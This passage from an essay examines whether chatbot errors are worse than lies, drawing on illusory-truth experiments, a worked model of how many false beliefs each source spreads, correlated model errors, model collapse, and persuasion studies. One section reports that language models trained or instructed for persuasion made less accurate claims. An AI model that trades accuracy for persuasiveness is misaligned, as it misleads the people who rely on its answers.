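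In the second experiment, 293 students rated how interesting 66 statements were, and some of the statements appeared twice. The students later rated the truth of 88 statements, some old and some new. The researchers told one group that the statements' author had instructions to include some obvious lies, and another that the author had instructions to write without regard for the truth. Half the students heard this before they read anything, and half only before the final ratings.

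Warnings given beforehand reduced the credibility that statements gained from repetition in every group. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, also found that warnings weaken this effect, and they think this happens because people read more sceptically. Warnings given afterwards reduced the effect for lies but not for bullshit. Students who learned only at the end that the author had been indifferent to truth still rated the repeated false statements as highly truthful, and repetition had a stronger effect in this group than in any other.

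Students might have assumed that a liar's text contains more falsehoods than a bullshitter's, so in the third experiment the researchers told 318 students that exactly half of the statements were false, whatever the source. The pattern was the same. This is the best evidence so far for Frankfurt's ranking, read as a claim about hearers, because the expected number of falsehoods no longer explains the difference.

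This evidence is still narrow. The participants were students and the statements were trivia. Petrocelli told Dolan that he had tested only one way bullshit might be insidious, and that the students had read a description of a bullshitter rather than meeting one. Dolan reports no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much difference the late warning made. None of these experiments measured how bullshitting affects the speaker.

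Hicks, Humphries and Slater want people to call chatbot output "bullshit" partly because they think the word will make the public more careful. In Petrocelli's experiments, that description helped when people heard it before they read the statements, but people who heard it afterwards went on believing what they had read. Somebody who learns about invented references after a year of using a chatbot could be in a similar position. However, Petrocelli's participants thought that a person had written the statements, so the result may not carry over to machines.

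### A liar with a thousand readers and a chatbot with a million

Petrocelli's participants all read the same number of statements, whichever source they had heard about. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot may have far more readers than any one liar, and this could matter more than how sceptical each reader is. A simple model makes the comparison easier to see:

false beliefs = readers × statements each × share false × share left uncorrected × share believed

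Suppose a liar tells each of his 1,000 readers 100 things on 100 different subjects, lying about one and getting the other 99 right. A chatbot gives each of its 1,000,000 readers 100 answers and is wrong 5 per cent of the time on every subject. Assume for now that readers believe half of the false statements from either source and never correct a false belief. The liar then causes 1,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 500 false beliefs, and the chatbot causes 1,000,000 × 5 × 0.5 = 2,500,000.

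| Assumption changed | Liar | Chatbot | Chatbot's total divided by the liar's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 2,500,000 | 5,000 |
| The chatbot is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time | 500 | 250,000 | 500 |
| Readers correct nine in ten of the chatbot's errors but none of the lies | 500 | 250,000 | 500 |
| Readers believe 90 per cent of the lies and 10 per cent of the chatbot's errors | 900 | 500,000 | 556 |
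| All three changes | 900 | 5,000 | 5.6 |
| Only the audience: 1,000 readers each | 500 | 2,500 | 5 |
| All three changes, and 1,000 readers each | 900 | 5 | 0.006 |

The chatbot causes more false beliefs than the liar as long as it keeps its audience, even when accuracy, checking and trust all favour it. With equal audiences, either one can cause more. Most of the difference in the first row therefore comes from audience size, and a liar can have a large audience too. If he owned a television channel with a million viewers, he would cause 500,000 false beliefs, a fifth of the chatbot's total. The calculation is a reason to worry about any widely used source that is sometimes wrong, but it does not show that indifference is worse than lying.

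Counting false beliefs also treats them as equally important. Liars pick subjects that matter to them, such as whether a drug is safe, while many of a chatbot's mistakes concern minor details. For the two totals in the first row to be equal, a false belief caused by the liar would have to do 5,000 times as much harm as an average chatbot error. That could easily happen if the lie were about the drug and the errors were wrong dates.

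The count also leaves out what people would otherwise have believed. Suppose that without either source, each reader would have been wrong about 20 of the 100 subjects. Someone who believed everything the chatbot said would be wrong about five, and someone who believed everything the liar said would be wrong about only one, since he is honest about the other 99. By this measure both sources improve people's knowledge, and the liar improves it more for each reader.

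Changing whether the chatbot's errors coincide would not alter any total in the table, but it would alter how easily people could find the errors. Suppose three friends put the same yes-or-no question to the chatbot separately and accept the majority answer. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three answers are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7 per cent, roughly a seventh of the original rate. If the chatbot makes the same mistakes with everyone, the friends always agree with one another and are wrong 5 per cent of the time. On the other hand, a single published correction could then help all of them, whereas nobody would publish corrections for a million different mistakes.

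### Whether errors coincide

Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it looks, because chatbots seem to make many of the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Errors were especially similar among larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

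Language models can make writing more uniform without making it false. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that short stories by writers who got ideas from a language model were rated as more creative on average, but resembled one another more than stories by writers working alone. This is evidence that a shared tool reduces variety. Because the texts were fiction, it does not show whether accuracy changes too. Wachter and colleagues expect that chatbots will likewise make knowledge more uniform, and simpler, over time. They argue for this prediction but do not measure it, and they write that the harms of careless speech "resist easy quantification".

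Errors could also build up if developers train new models on text that older models wrote. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and later versions became incoherent. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline "model collapse".

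The main reply is that Shumailov's team replaced the old training text with generated text at each step, which no developer has to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues kept the original text and added the generated text to it. Errors then no longer grew without limit, in a mathematical model and in experiments with several types of generative model. This is probably the more realistic case, since the web contains both human and generated writing. But avoiding collapse only means that models keep writing roughly as well as before. They could still learn a false statement that earlier chatbots had spread widely, and if several companies trained on the same text, their models would share the mistake.

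### Checking and trust

Readers check a claim only if they have some reason to doubt it. Mercier (2017) argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly believed, because they are good at evaluating what others tell them. If he is right, people should believe well under half of the false statements they read, which is the share used in the calculation. The same would apply to a liar's statements, so vigilance would change the comparison only if people were better at detecting falsehoods from one source than from the other.

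People may be worse at detecting a chatbot's errors than a person's lies. A listener can often ask what a speaker stands to gain, but this doesn't help with a wrong date in a chatbot's answer, which serves no one's interest. The chatbot's wording helps little, since participants in Steyvers's study were hardly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Being mostly accurate may also make a source's errors more believable. Navarrete and her colleagues placed unfamiliar statements among others that were either blatantly true or blatantly false. Contrary to their prediction, people found the unfamiliar statements more credible among the true ones, whether or not they had seen them before. A wrong claim in a chatbot's reply often appears among several that the reader knows are right. A competent liar includes truths to get this effect, but a chatbot gets it simply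 by being right most of the time.

The calculation should therefore assume that trust rises as the error rate falls, which reduces the benefit of fewer errors. If the chatbot's error rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, but readers believe 80 per cent of its errors instead of half, the number of believed errors falls only from 2,500,000 to 2,000,000.

### What persuasion does to accuracy

The error rate also differs greatly between tests of current models, and it depends on what developers and users have set the model to do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants. They used 19 language models, some with extra training in persuasion, on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

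Post-training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27 per cent. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual had less effect. The methods worked by getting models to use more information, quickly and strategically. When they made a model more persuasive, they also systematically made its claims less accurate.

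This supports part of Frankfurt's view. If developers train a model to have an effect on its audience without also training it for accuracy, its accuracy can fall even though nobody chose a falsehood. But the finding does not show that people were persuaded because the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains to the use of information, so a model that has to supply many facts may run out of reliable ones. A developer could test this by rewarding persuasion and accuracy together and measuring how much persuasiveness the model loses.

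### When chatbots correct false beliefs

In another experiment, a chatbot made people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to argue against the theory, then replied to those reasons over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and judged 99.2 per cent true and none false.

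GPT-4 Turbo could do this because plenty of published evidence contradicts popular conspiracy theories, and the researchers had told it to argue for the better-supported side. If the argument in "ChatGPT is bullshit" is right, the model was as indifferent to truth in these conversations as in any others, and a model that is indifferent in that sense can make people's beliefs more accurate for months. Its claims helped the participants because they were true and answered the participants' particular reasons.

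The same model would presumably have argued the other way if the researchers had asked it to and its safeguards had allowed it. If you discover that a person lies about a subject, you learn which way his statements on it are likely to be wrong. But knowing that a chatbot will argue for whichever side it is told to take doesn't help you judge a particular answer unless you also know its instructions, and companies that build chatbots into their products often keep those private. Costello's participants could safely rely on the model because the researchers had chosen a goal that the evidence supported, but a customer talking to a company's sales assistant can't be sure that the company has done the same.
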